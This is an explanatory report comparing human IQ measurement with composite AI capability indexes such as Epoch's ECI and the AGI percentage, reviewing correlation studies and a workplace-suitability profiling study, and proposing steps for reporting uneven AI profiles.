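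Gemini 3.1 Pro's results on pattern puzzles differed widely between the two May 2026 studies. It solved 80% of the puzzles in the test by Galatzer-Levy and colleagues, but earned only 29% of the points on Matrix Reasoning when Shen and colleagues gave it the task at the age-16 level. The studies used different items, stopping rules and response methods. On a scale with a mean of 100, a difference in administration of this size could move a perceptual index by dozens of points. Later models may also have different perceptual scores, since the Gemini models had the most room to improve on visual tasks.

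## Testing whether a single AI score has the support that an IQ has

A full-scale IQ (FSIQ) can still be interpreted when a person's profile is uneven, for three reasons. The person belongs to the norm group, the abilities behind the total correlate across that group, and in most studies the total predicted school results about as well for people with uneven profiles as for people with flat ones. GPT-5.4 got an FSIQ of 103 on web-based versions of the Wechsler tasks, but it had no norm group to belong to. Other single scores for AI systems draw on many more tests, and some have better support.

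### How three AI scores work

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult. It divides thinking into ten domains taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which sorts human abilities into broad ones, such as fluid reasoning, and the narrower skills beneath them. Each domain is worth 10%, so a system that meets the adult standard in all ten scores 100%. The table gives the paper's scores for two OpenAI models, out of 10 in each domain, next to those of two imaginary systems.

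| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Six full, four empty | Same score throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 10 | 6 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 10 | 6 |
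| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 27% | 57% | 60% | 60% |

Both imaginary systems score 60%, although one matches an educated adult in six domains and can do nothing in the other four. Any of the 210 possible sets of six domains would give the same score, whereas a system can reach 100% only by matching the adult in all ten. The percentage is therefore ambiguous in the middle of the scale, where GPT-5 is, but not at the top.

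The percentage does handle extreme strengths better than the FSIQ. No domain can contribute more than 10%, so knowledge far beyond an educated adult's can't make up for a missing ability. In GPT-5.4's FSIQ, index scores of 137 and 167 made up for missing ability in this way.

The "well-educated adult" is only a description, not a norm group. An FSIQ of 57 would place someone about 2.9 standard deviations below average, but GPT-5's 57% is a tally of tasks passed and doesn't show how it ranks among people. Many of those tasks have to be assessed by hand, so the score isn't updated automatically as new models appear, and the 57% dates from 2025.

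The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. It combines about 39 standard AI tests, called benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues introduced the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), because single benchmarks soon become too easy to show long-term trends. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the model's general capability and on the benchmark's difficulty and slope:

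expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty is expected to score 50%, and the benchmark's slope sets how quickly scores rise around that point. If a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model at 140 should score 12% and one at 160 should score 88%. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores. Two models can then be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests they did take.

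Epoch sets the ECI scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 and GPT-5 150. An ECI of 150 means that a model is level with GPT-5, whereas an IQ of 150 would put a person in the top 0.04%. Epoch calls absolute ECI values meaningless and tells readers to compare models with each other. The reference group is the set of AI models with enough results, and when Epoch adds new models, a model's value can shift slightly even if its own results haven't changed. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro 154, with a range of 151.5 to 158.4. Epoch's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, gives it 167.

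An ECI value needs at least four benchmark results. The choice of benchmarks matters little for a model that is about equally good at everything, but an uneven model's value depends on it. Developers may publish only their models' best results, which would be like choosing an IQ composite after seeing the scores. Epoch reduces this problem by running tests itself and collecting results from independent leaderboards. It also warns that highly specialised models may get low values despite being very capable in their own field.

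The third score is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. It combines tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. The company runs every model through the same set-up, so the results are easier to compare than a mixture of published scores. But the index has no human norm group, and its values depend on the index version and the model's settings. GPT-6 Astra scores 57 at its maximum effort setting and 43 at its lowest. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the same model 53 at maximum effort, level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The company revised the index that month, which may explain the four-point difference. The highest value reported so far is 65, for Claude Fable 5.2, in PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

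| | AGI percentage | Epoch Capabilities Index | Artificial Analysis index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made from | Ten domains at 10% each | About 39 benchmarks, fitted to one scale | The company's own runs of a fixed set of tests |
| What fixes the scale | A well-educated adult scores 100% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150 | The tests in the current version |
| Compares a model with | A described person | Other AI models | Other AI models |
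| Recent value | GPT-5: 57% | GPT-6 Astra: 167 | Claude Fable 5.2: 65 |

None of the three has a norm group in the Wechsler sense. The two indexes do draw on a population of AI models, which is enough to test whether abilities correlate in that population.

### Whether abilities go together across models

AI models' scores on different tests correlate positively, and more strongly than people's do. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, collected test results in March 2024 from Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. After removing near-copies and models no longer on the site, they had 591 models with scores on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. All 66 correlations between tests were positive and averaged 0.73, whereas mental tests in people typically correlate at 0.45 to 0.50. A general factor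 accounted for 66% of the variance.

Test scores correlate more strongly in language models than in people, partly because of the tests themselves. Language models don't get tired, so researchers can give them hundreds of questions (the median test had 300), and long tests have little measurement error to weaken the correlations. For the six tests with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation was 0.63, which is still higher than in people.

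Newer studies have found similar results. Besides running the neuropsychological tests described earlier, Haznitrama and colleagues analysed published benchmark scores. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used 12 benchmarks from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard and found that every pair was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, studied major models released from 2019 to 2025. The shares below aren't strictly comparable, because some studies used factor analysis and others used principal component analysis, a related method.

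| Source | What it covered | Variance on the first factor or component |
|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 model configurations, 12 benchmarks | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| People, as cited by Ilić and Gignac | Many test batteries | 40% to 50% |

The studies overlap, since Haznitrama and colleagues also took their scores from Artificial Analysis. Some studies find more than one factor. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explains almost 70% of the variance, but up to three are larger than chance would produce. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component of the ECI data captures only about half the variance. The second component, which is borderline significant, separates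 Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. Models that score high on it do well on tasks that involve using software and less well on vision and mathematics.

Progress over time inflates these correlations, because most studies of AI models pool several years of releases and newer models are better at nearly everything. The same happens with children. Older children do better than younger ones on almost every task, so raw scores on different tasks correlate more strongly in a mixed group of 6- to 16-year-olds than among children of one age. Age norms remove this effect from Wechsler scores.

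Suppose two benchmark scores correlate at 0.3 among models released in the same month. If general progress over several years adds shared variance twice as large as the variance within a month, the correlation across models from all those years is (0.3 + 2) / (1 + 2), or 0.77. That is close to the published averages, even though the abilities are only weakly related in any one month. Epoch AI makes a similar point about its own median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. Some of these benchmarks have results going back to 2019, and models released years apart rank the same way on almost any test.

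Zhu adjusted every score for release date, much as age norms adjust children's scores for age. The first factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. This drop of about 15 points is uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point drop. Krakauer instead grouped models by release period. Four benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.90 among eight models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but 0.43 among four models released from September 2024 on. The first component's share of the variance fell from 92% to 64%.

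Krakauer links the change to the arrival of models specialised for step-by-step reasoning, and calls the results provisional. Four models are too few to show much, because they can differ along at most three dimensions. The first component would therefore explain at least a third of the variance even if the benchmarks were unrelated.

The positive correlations could have two different causes. In what Epoch calls the "deep" case, one underlying ability drives performance on all sorts of tasks, so improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" case, the abilities are separate, but companies work on them all at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look about the same either way. Epoch takes the second component as a little evidence for the contingent case, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models were unexceptional at advanced mathematics.

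The difference matters most for abilities that nobody has measured. If the cause is deep, a model with a high ECI will probably also be good at a task that no benchmark covers. If it is contingent, the model's performance on that task will depend on whether the developer has worked on something similar. People raise a related question about the general factor in humans, but psychologists can at least give a new test to people who haven't prepared for it. Outsiders can't be sure that an AI model is unprepared, because they don't know what was in its training data.

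### An average gap and a missing correlation

In the 2024 study by Galatzer-Levy and colleagues, six models averaged 136 on Wechsler verbal comprehension and 57 on perceptual reasoning. This gap doesn't show that the positive manifold breaks down in AI once perceptual scores are included, because a difference between averages has no effect on a correlation. Subtracting 80 points from every model's perceptual score would leave the correlation between verbal and perceptual scores unchanged.

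Across the six models' published scores, verbal comprehension and perceptual reasoning correlate at 0.49, about the same as the 0.5 assumed for people. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest score on both, and Gemini 1.5 Flash had the lowest verbal score and tied for the lowest perceptual score. With only six models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.9, so these scores don't establish a positive manifold, but they don't support the claim that one is absent either.

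Scores at the end of a scale make it harder to tell whether a single score is justified. Three of the six models got the minimum perceptual reasoning score of 50, so the test can't show which of them was best, and three got the maximum working memory score of 150. The correlation between these two indexes is −0.08, but with so many scores at the limits, it would probably be weak whatever the true relationship. If all six models had scored 50 on perceptual reasoning, the correlation could not have been calculated. Krakauer describes the same problem with benchmarks that have become too easy: once all the leading models score above 90%, the differences between them nearly vanish, and so does the information about how scores on different benchmarks are related.

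This kind of research needs tests on which models' scores differ, and few of these studies include pictures. Ilić and Gignac had no spatial tests, so they declined to call their factor "artificial general intelligence". Zhu excluded the one benchmark with images from the main analysis, because requiring it would have cut the sample from 96 to at most 66. The evidence for a positive manifold is therefore strong for text but limited for the abilities on which models did worst on the Wechsler test.

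### What an AI index predicts

Zhu also hid each of four economic benchmarks in turn and predicted it from the other eleven benchmarks. These four imitate paid professional work or tasks that require using several tools in sequence. A simple average of the other eleven explained 77% of the variation between models. In Slaughter's study of adults, the FSIQ explained 26% to 47% of the variation in achievement scores.

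The comparison makes the AI index look stronger than it is. Release date and model size explained 46% of the variation on the same benchmarks, so a good part of the 77% reflects newer models being better. By subtraction, the index explains somewhat more than half of the remaining variation, which is still a strong result. The eleven predictors also included the other three economic benchmarks. Zhu acknowledges that hiding all four at once would have been a harder test, but did not run it.

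Predictions for a single model have a wide margin of error. The typical error was 0.47 standard deviations, so a model that the index expects to be exactly average on an economic benchmark could score anywhere between about the 18th and 82nd percentiles. Replacing the single average with three separate factors raised the explained variation from 77% to 81%. The three factors predicted better than the average with two of the four statistical methods Zhu tried and worse with the other two, but the first two methods made smaller errors. This resembles the human result, in which the total score provides most of the predictive power and the profile adds some.

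An index is of little use if it depends heavily on which benchmarks it includes. *Messier* (2026) reports a scale fitted to a different mix of benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks. Its ranking of 74 models correlated at 0.84 with Epoch's. At that correlation, the two scales would put roughly one pair of models in six in opposite orders, mostly pairs with close scores. The broad ranking is therefore dependable, but a lead of a point or two could reverse with a different set of benchmarks.

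Some evidence also links the ECI to a measure with a meaning outside the benchmarks. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) points out that the ECI has no such anchor, which lets it combine so many benchmarks. But the two measures move together. When Epoch launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. One reader's notes on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* report that single benchmarks, with a median R² of 0.62, tracked the horizons less well than the combined scale did. Some single benchmarks did better, but they shared at most 13 models with METR, so their better fit was probably chance.

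At that rate, the 17 points between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra would mean a time horizon about ten times as long. Epoch doesn't claim that the rate has held since launch. Two quantities that both rise every year will also tend to correlate, even if they are otherwise barely related.

According to the same notes, some of the predictions for single benchmarks were badly off and the misses followed a pattern, which fits the second component in Epoch's analysis. The ECI's correlations with the benchmarks that go into it have a median of 0.90, but one is as low as 0.46. Developers can also train models to do well on well-known benchmarks, which raises the index without an equal gain elsewhere. Epoch thinks this is more common among models whose weights anyone can download, so the index may overrate them.

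Newer tests can reveal weaknesses that the index doesn't. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether models improve with experience. The first results suggest that they struggle to do so. GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory storage also suggests this weakness. Few standard benchmarks test learning across attempts, so an index made from them could keep rising while this ability stayed poor.

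As with the FSIQ and school achievement, the evidence on prediction covers only how well the scores predict results on other tests. Zhu's results don't show whether the scores predict how well a model does real professional work, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that their percentage isn't a direct predictor of automation. Watkins and colleagues compared prediction for children with flat and uneven profiles, but Zhu didn't make that comparison for models. Epoch's warning about specialised models suggests that the index would predict less well for models with uneven profiles.

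### Ranking models and comparing them with people

AI models have very uneven profiles by human standards, but most are quite flat compared with other models, because a model near the top of one benchmark is usually near the top of the others. Scores in Zhu's data correlate at 0.79 on average. If five abilities correlated at that level, a model's best and worst scores relative to other models would be an average of 16 points apart on the IQ scale, compared with 25 points for people whose abilities correlate at 0.5. The gap is probably wider among models released at about the same time, because their scores correlate less.

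An index can therefore rank models well and still be a poor way to compare them with people. Suppose that, on a scale where people average 100, model A scores 120 for verbal ability and 40 for perceptual ability, and model B scores 140 and 60. B is better at both, so any weighted total puts it ahead of A. B's average of 100 ranks it correctly, but anyone who took B to be like an average person would be wrong by 40 points on each ability. A third model, with 150 and 45, would come just behind B if the two abilities counted equally and ahead of it if verbal ability counted twice. The weights can change the order of two models only when each is better at something, and high correlations between abilities make that less common.

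A ranking is not enough to support a claim of human-level AI. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (June 2026) checked a common argument, that AI systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, against several types of definition. The argument can succeed if AGI means doing better than people on a chosen set of tasks. Under the definition used by Hendrycks and colleagues, a system has to match the adult across the whole cognitive profile, and the models they tested did not.

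Aguilera Briones objects that the argument takes its well-educated adult from a demanding definition but its test from a lenient one. He doesn't say that parity across the whole profile is the correct requirement. Someone who thinks the demanding definition sets the bar in the wrong place can say so, but then has to defend the lenient one openly. He also points out that a test standardised on people may not measure the same property in a machine. He rates each definition on five criteria but declines to add up the ratings, because he thinks a total would hide the disagreements. He made all the ratings himself, and his evidence about AI systems dates from 2024 and 2025, so newer models may have closed some of the gaps.

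Requiring parity in every domain removes the ambiguity of the 60% score, because strengths can no longer offset weaknesses. But if the standard is the average educated adult, most educated adults would fail it. When ten abilities correlate at 0.5, only one person in eleven is at or above average on all of them. Even if the threshold were one standard deviation below average in each domain, about 46% of people would meet it in all ten.

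Hendrycks and colleagues set a different standard, based on abilities that well-educated people frequently have, and its difficulty is hard to judge without data. Giving the full set of tasks to a sample of educated adults would show how difficult it is. If most of them scored close to 100%, GPT-5's 57% would be a real gap. If many of them scored 80%, because they had forgotten their calculus or couldn't keep a beat, then few people would meet the 100% standard, and the gap between GPT-5 and an ordinary educated adult would be smaller than the percentage suggests.

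## Reporting an uneven AI profile step by step

An evaluator reporting on an uneven AI system can borrow most of the procedure from clinicians. It has seven steps, each with some support from research or rulings on human IQ scores.

| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| 1. Name the decision the report serves | The same IQ can predict a child's school results fairly well and still describe the child badly |
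| 2. Fix the domains and any composite before seeing scores | When Taipei pupils could qualify on any of six composites, 73% passed instead of 51% |
| 3. Report each domain with its error and any ceiling or floor | A single sitting can miss a person's true score by ten points in either direction |
| 4. Test the gaps between domains | Error alone would give 29% of children with five equal abilities at least one "significant" gap |
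| 5. Say whose base rate applies, people's or models' | About 39% of American adults exceeded a limit meant to single out 7% |
| 6. Decide whether one number answers the question | The total was the strongest single predictor of achievement, but index scores added more when they were far apart |
| 7. Write what the number may not be used for | Florida treated an IQ above 70 as conclusive, and the Supreme Court struck the rule down |

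### A study that matches AI systems to jobs

The steps are easiest to follow in a real example. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) describe how organisations can decide which tasks to try giving to an AI system. They released the study in August 2026 with support from the consulting firm Accenture.

Prunty and colleagues began with 18 capabilities from psychology, such as planning, working memory and understanding other people's intentions. For each one, they wrote a rubric that grades how much of the capability a question demands, from 0 (none) to 5 (an amount that only a small minority of people have). This way of grading questions comes from *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, graded 19,576 questions from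 22 existing benchmarks. The two models' grades differed so much for attention, and for remembering to carry out a plan, that the researchers dropped both capabilities. They merged the other 16 into eight, because questions that demand one capability often demand several others.

Six systems from Google and OpenAI answered the questions. A statistical model then estimated how much of each capability a system has from its pattern of right and wrong answers.

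Separately, 410 employees in six kinds of job each picked the five most important activities in their work from a list of 18, which included checking, communicating and writing code. For each activity, they chose the five capabilities it needs most and divided 100 points among them. Prunty and colleagues combined these weights with the capability estimates to score each system's suitability for each activity.

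### How the weakest ability can decide the result

For each capability that a question needs, a system has a margin, which is its capability minus the question's demand. Averaging the margins would let a strength make up for a weakness, as it does in a full-scale IQ. Prunty and colleagues used a soft-minimum instead:

score = α − (1/τ) × ln[(e^(−τm₁) + … + e^(−τm_K)) / K]

Here m₁ to m_K are the margins for the K capabilities the question needs, and τ sets how strongly the weakest one dominates. The constant α is the same for all systems. The chance of a right answer is 1 / (1 + e^(−score)).

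Suppose a question needs three capabilities and a system's margins are 2, 2 and −2. With α at 0, the result depends on τ:

| Rule | Score | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the margins (τ close to 0) | 0.67 | 66% |
| Soft-minimum with τ = 1, as in the study | −0.94 | 28% |
| Soft-minimum with τ = 2 | −1.45 | 19% |
| Weakest margin only (τ very large) | −2 | 12% |

With τ = 1, each margin of 2 adds only 0.14 to the sum inside the brackets, while the margin of −2 adds 7.39, so the sum depends almost entirely on the weakness. A system with a margin of 0.67 on all three capabilities would have a 66% chance under any of these rules. Scatter lowers the soft-minimum but doesn't affect the full-scale IQ formula.

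This fits many real tasks. Prunty and colleagues give the example of driving, where excellent spatial reasoning doesn't help someone who has never learned the actions involved.

Prunty and colleagues have weaker evidence for setting τ at 1. They invented 20 systems with known capabilities, simulated their answers, and checked whether the method could recover the profiles. The correlation between true and estimated capabilities averaged 0.84 with τ = 1 and 0.79 with plain averaging. But in each test they generated the answers with the same rule that the analysis assumed. The results show that the method can recover a profile if the rule is right. They acknowledge that the simulations don't show whether real performance follows the rule. A simple check would be to fit the method to most of the six systems' answers with several values of τ and see which value best predicts the rest.

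### Fixing the decision and the domains

Prunty and colleagues say their scores are for choosing which tasks deserve a trial with AI, and do not replace the trial. A company that wants to know whether a system can answer customers without supervision needs other evidence.

They also chose the eight domains from the graded questions before looking at the systems' scores, so they could not have picked domains to suit a particular system. Gemini 3 Flash both graded the questions and was one of the six systems that answered them, which is awkward. Prunty and colleagues argue that applying a human-written rubric is a separate role from taking the test, and they averaged its grades with GPT-4o's, which should help. A sample of grades from human experts would have been a better safeguard.

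A critic can still object that the choice of domains is itself a judgement, and other researchers have chosen differently:

- Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose a template for Google DeepMind with ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions such as planning, problem solving and social cognition.
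- The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses nine abilities, each with five levels. They include creativity, manipulation and robotic intelligence.
- The *General Scales* method has 18 dimensions. According to the list in *Scales++* (2025), five of them are kinds of knowledge, so a plain average would favour a knowledgeable system.

The choice of domains can change a total score by several points. GPT-5 scored 57% on the ten domains that Hendrycks and colleagues used to define AGI. Speed is one of those domains, but Burnell and colleagues leave it out of their ten faculties because it also depends on hardware and network connections. Without speed, GPT-5's score would be 60%. If the two long-term memory domains also counted as one, it would be 65%.

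No experiment can show which list is correct, because each reflects a view of what matters. An evaluator can explain the choice of list before testing, then show how the result changes under a different one. If the conclusion is the same under both, the choice didn't matter much.

Merging domains is also a judgement. The workplace study reached its eight domains by merging capabilities whose demands went together closely enough to pass a cut-off, and a stricter cut-off would have left more domains. One merged domain, action planning and simulation, combines planning, learned procedures, imagining outcomes and spatial reasoning. A system that plans well but can't navigate a room would get a single middling estimate for that domain. Clinicians face the same problem when a person's scores on the two subtests in an index are far apart.

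### Errors, ceilings and gaps

These are the estimates for the six systems, with the standard deviation of the error in brackets. Instrumental reasoning covers cause and effect and the uses of objects. Object permanence means knowing that things still exist when out of sight.

| Capability | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | o4-mini | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5-nano | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
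| Semantic memory (facts) | 6.25 (0.38) | 6.12 (0.37) | 6.34 (0.40) | 5.73 (0.41) | 6.17 (0.41) | 2.95 (0.23) |
| Social cognition | 4.79 (0.42) | 4.18 (0.40) | 4.42 (0.47) | 4.18 (0.48) | 2.59 (0.25) | 4.32 (0.50) |
| Language | 5.03 (0.41) | 4.96 (0.43) | 2.90 (0.27) | 4.93 (0.48) | 2.22 (0.18) | 4.07 (0.52) |
| Information integration and control | 4.90 (0.41) | 5.06 (0.44) | 2.92 (0.32) | 2.21 (0.21) | 4.19 (0.51) | 2.91 (0.39) |
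| Episodic memory (events) | 2.67 (0.18) | 2.93 (0.26) | 3.23 (0.42) | 2.98 (0.48) | 4.51 (0.50) | 3.06 (0.47) |
| Action planning and simulation | 4.25 (0.34) | 2.37 (0.15) | 1.63 (0.15) | 0.03 (0.12) | 1.34 (0.14) | 2.31 (0.25) |
| Instrumental reasoning | 1.44 (0.12) | 1.32 (0.13) | 1.71 (0.15) | 2.05 (0.25) | 1.30 (0.15) | −0.51 (0.12) |
| Object permanence | 0.27 (0.13) | 0.11 (0.13) | −0.10 (0.13) | 0.19 (0.14) | −0.34 (0.13) | 1.58 (0.24) |
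| Average | 3.70 | 3.38 | 2.88 | 2.79 | 2.75 | 2.58 |

The errors are larger for strong capabilities than for weak ones. Under the soft-minimum, a strong capability rarely determines whether an answer is right, so the answers contain little information about how strong it is.

Semantic memory scores also have a ceiling. Five systems score about 6, but no question in the battery demands more than level 4 of any capability, so the battery can't locate the limits of their knowledge. Comparing scores with question levels is only approximate, because the zero point of the scale depends on α. Even so, a report should mark these estimates as near the ceiling and not use them to rank the five systems on knowledge.

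The errors in the table are probably too small, because the analysis treats the grades as exact. On the capability where the two graders disagreed most, their grades differed by 0.93 levels on average. If both graded a capability half a level too high throughout, its estimate would be about half a point too high, which is as large as the largest errors in the table. Burnell and colleagues name three sources of uncertainty that a profile should cover: the quality of the tasks, whether the tasks measure the intended faculty, and how much a system's results vary when it repeats the same task.

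Many published AI scores come with less information than this. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% of the scores lacked at least one setting needed to reproduce them. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than 5% in about half of cases. Reuel and colleagues suggest that every score should be traceable through five levels, so that a reader who doubts a composite can find the results behind it: the family of tests, any composite, the benchmark, the part of the benchmark and the scoring rule.

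An evaluator can test whether gaps are significant much as a clinician does. Gemini 3.1 Pro leads Gemini 3 Flash in action planning by 1.88 points. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.34² + 0.15²), or 0.37, so a gap above 0.73 is significant at the 5% level. None of the other seven gaps between these two systems is significant, and planning accounts for about three quarters of the difference in their averages. By the same test, neither Gemini 3 model is significantly ahead of GPT-5-nano in information integration and control, although Prunty and colleagues write that the two models separate clearly from the rest there.

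Comparing domains within one system is harder. A clinician can usually assume that the errors in two index scores are unrelated, but the errors in an AI system's capability scores can be strongly correlated because most questions need several capabilities at once. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the largest correlation between the errors in two capabilities is 0.88. Evaluators should therefore calculate the error of each gap directly from the statistical model. They should also account for the number of comparisons, since eight domains form 28 pairs. If all eight capabilities were equal and their errors independent, testing every pair at the usual 5% level would give a 51% chance of at least one false alarm.

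### Whose base rate applies

Prunty and colleagues found that the six profiles have a remarkably similar shape, although the systems differ in overall level. Knowledge, language and social cognition are generally high, while planning, instrumental reasoning and object permanence are low. The table mostly supports this. Across pairs of systems, the eight estimates have an average correlation of 0.73, ranging from 0.42 for GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.94 for the two Gemini 3 models.

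However, the differences in level are uneven across the profile. Information integration and action planning account for about 95% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over GPT-4o-mini. Gemini 3.1 Pro also has the lowest episodic memory estimate of the six systems, although only GPT-5-nano is significantly ahead of it. Two systems can also have nearly the same level but very different profiles. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-nano average 2.79 and 2.75, but GPT-4o-mini is 2.7 points ahead in language and 2.0 points behind in information integration.

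Part of the shared shape could come from the rubrics. Prunty and colleagues don't assume that level 3 in one capability is as hard as level 3 in another. If the graders gave high levels to fairly easy questions about facts, every system would seem to have an excellent memory for facts. Norm tables solve this problem for the Wechsler subtests, but nobody has collected norms for these questions.

The only available base rate comes from the six systems themselves. In five of them, semantic memory is 5.5 to 6.5 points above object permanence, so a gap of that size is ordinary in this group. Gemini 2.5 Flash is the exception, with a gap of 1.4 points. Six systems from two companies are too few for a proper base rate, and the evaluator should give their names and release dates because newer models may have different profiles.

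Google DeepMind's template would provide a human base rate. Burnell and colleagues want a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education to do the same tasks as the AI system, with the same instructions, response format and access to tools. For each of the ten faculties, the profile would show the percentage of these people that the system outperforms. The tasks should be private, so that systems can't have seen them in training, and an independent party should check the tasks and the results.

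This would put all ten faculties on a scale with a clear meaning, but a system that barely beats the best person in the sample would get the same 100% as one that is far better. The template also has no results yet, only three example profiles of hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues think existing tests leave large gaps in attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly's March 2026 announcement, launched a public competition to build the missing tests.

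### When one number is enough

Whether a single number will do depends on the decision from the first step.

A single overall score can track progress if its scale stays fixed. The averages in the workplace study are unsuitable because adding or removing a system can change α, and with it every system's level. An index like Epoch's, which fixes the values of two reference models, is better for this purpose.

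A single overall score is mostly enough to rank the models. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest suitability score for all 18 activities, and Gemini 3 Flash was consistently second. The employees gave the most weight to similar capabilities in nearly every activity, including planning, working memory and memory for facts, so the order barely changed between activities. The profile matters more below the top two. For example, GPT-4o-mini scored higher than the remaining three systems in building rapport, where language and social cognition count for more. But many places in the ranking are uncertain, because the 95% ranges overlapped for about 9 of the 15 pairs of systems in a typical activity.

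One number is not enough to compare an AI system with people, because the system's strengths can hide the abilities on which it falls far short. The evaluator needs the whole profile and a human sample.

Judging fitness for a job is the hardest case, and the workplace study is less convincing here than in its profiles. It calculates suitability as a weighted average of the capability estimates and no longer uses the soft-minimum. Suppose an activity depends equally on three capabilities. System A has levels of 5, 5 and 0, and system B has 3 on all three. A scores higher on suitability, 3.3 to 3.0. But if the activity demands level 2 of each capability, A's margins are 3, 3 and −2, and the study's soft-minimum gives it a 29% chance of success. B's margins are all 1, which gives it a 73% chance.

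Prunty and colleagues could not use the soft-minimum because employees rated how important each capability was, not how much of it the work demanded. They present the suitability scores as comparisons between systems, not as chances of success. They also tried formulas that penalise weaknesses more heavily, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still came first under all of them. But those formulas use the same importance ratings, and employees seldom chose object permanence, perhaps because people rarely notice using it. Object permanence is also the weakest capability of most of the systems, so the weights leave out much of what could go wrong.

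The suitability score can mislead because it covers only mental capabilities. The 18 activities include "tool use", which means handling physical tools or machines. Among employees in customer service, marketing and human resources, tool use had the highest average suitability of any activity, although all six systems were language models tested on text and had no hands. A profile based on the OECD's list would show the problem because the list includes manipulation and robotic intelligence. The OECD (2026) has since linked its indicators to occupations and found that some occupations are most exposed to language and reasoning systems and others to robotics and machine vision.

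Unevenness within a domain also matters for a job. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use if people can't tell which answers are reliable. It cites a field experiment in which AI helped management consultants with some realistic tasks but made their work worse on others that looked similar. A profile of eight domains can't replace a trial on the actual work, and Prunty and colleagues do not claim that it can. They did not compare their suitability scores with results from any workplace, so nobody yet knows whether the profile predicts success at work better than a single benchmark average.

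### What to write in the report

A report on Gemini 3.1 Pro that followed these steps could open like this:

> Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest overall level of six systems from Google and OpenAI on a set of text questions, with its clearest advantage in planning. Like most of the others, it did much worse on questions about cause and effect and about objects out of sight. We tested it without added tools. These results may help in choosing tasks for a trial, but they should not be used to compare the system with people, estimate how often it would succeed at a job, or approve it for work without supervision.

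Each limit is meant to prevent a mistake that a reader could easily make. The report includes the sentence about tools because companies often connect a model to other software, and Prunty and colleagues point out that a program that tracks background events could make up for weak object permanence. The report should also give the date, since a new version of the model needs a new profile.

A profile is harder to communicate than a single number. A manager choosing between two systems may not want 16 estimates with their errors, and a journalist will probably print the average. The OECD warns that benchmark results on their own are unclear to people outside AI, which is one reason for its five-level scales. Reuel and colleagues present the same evidence in one form for researchers and another for other readers, such as policymakers.

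*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures of unevenness as well as profiles. Reporting one such measure next to the overall level would take up little space. For example, the standard deviation of a system's eight estimates is about 2 for five of the systems and 1.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Until the domains have human norms, though, the standard deviation partly reflects how strictly the graders rated each capability.

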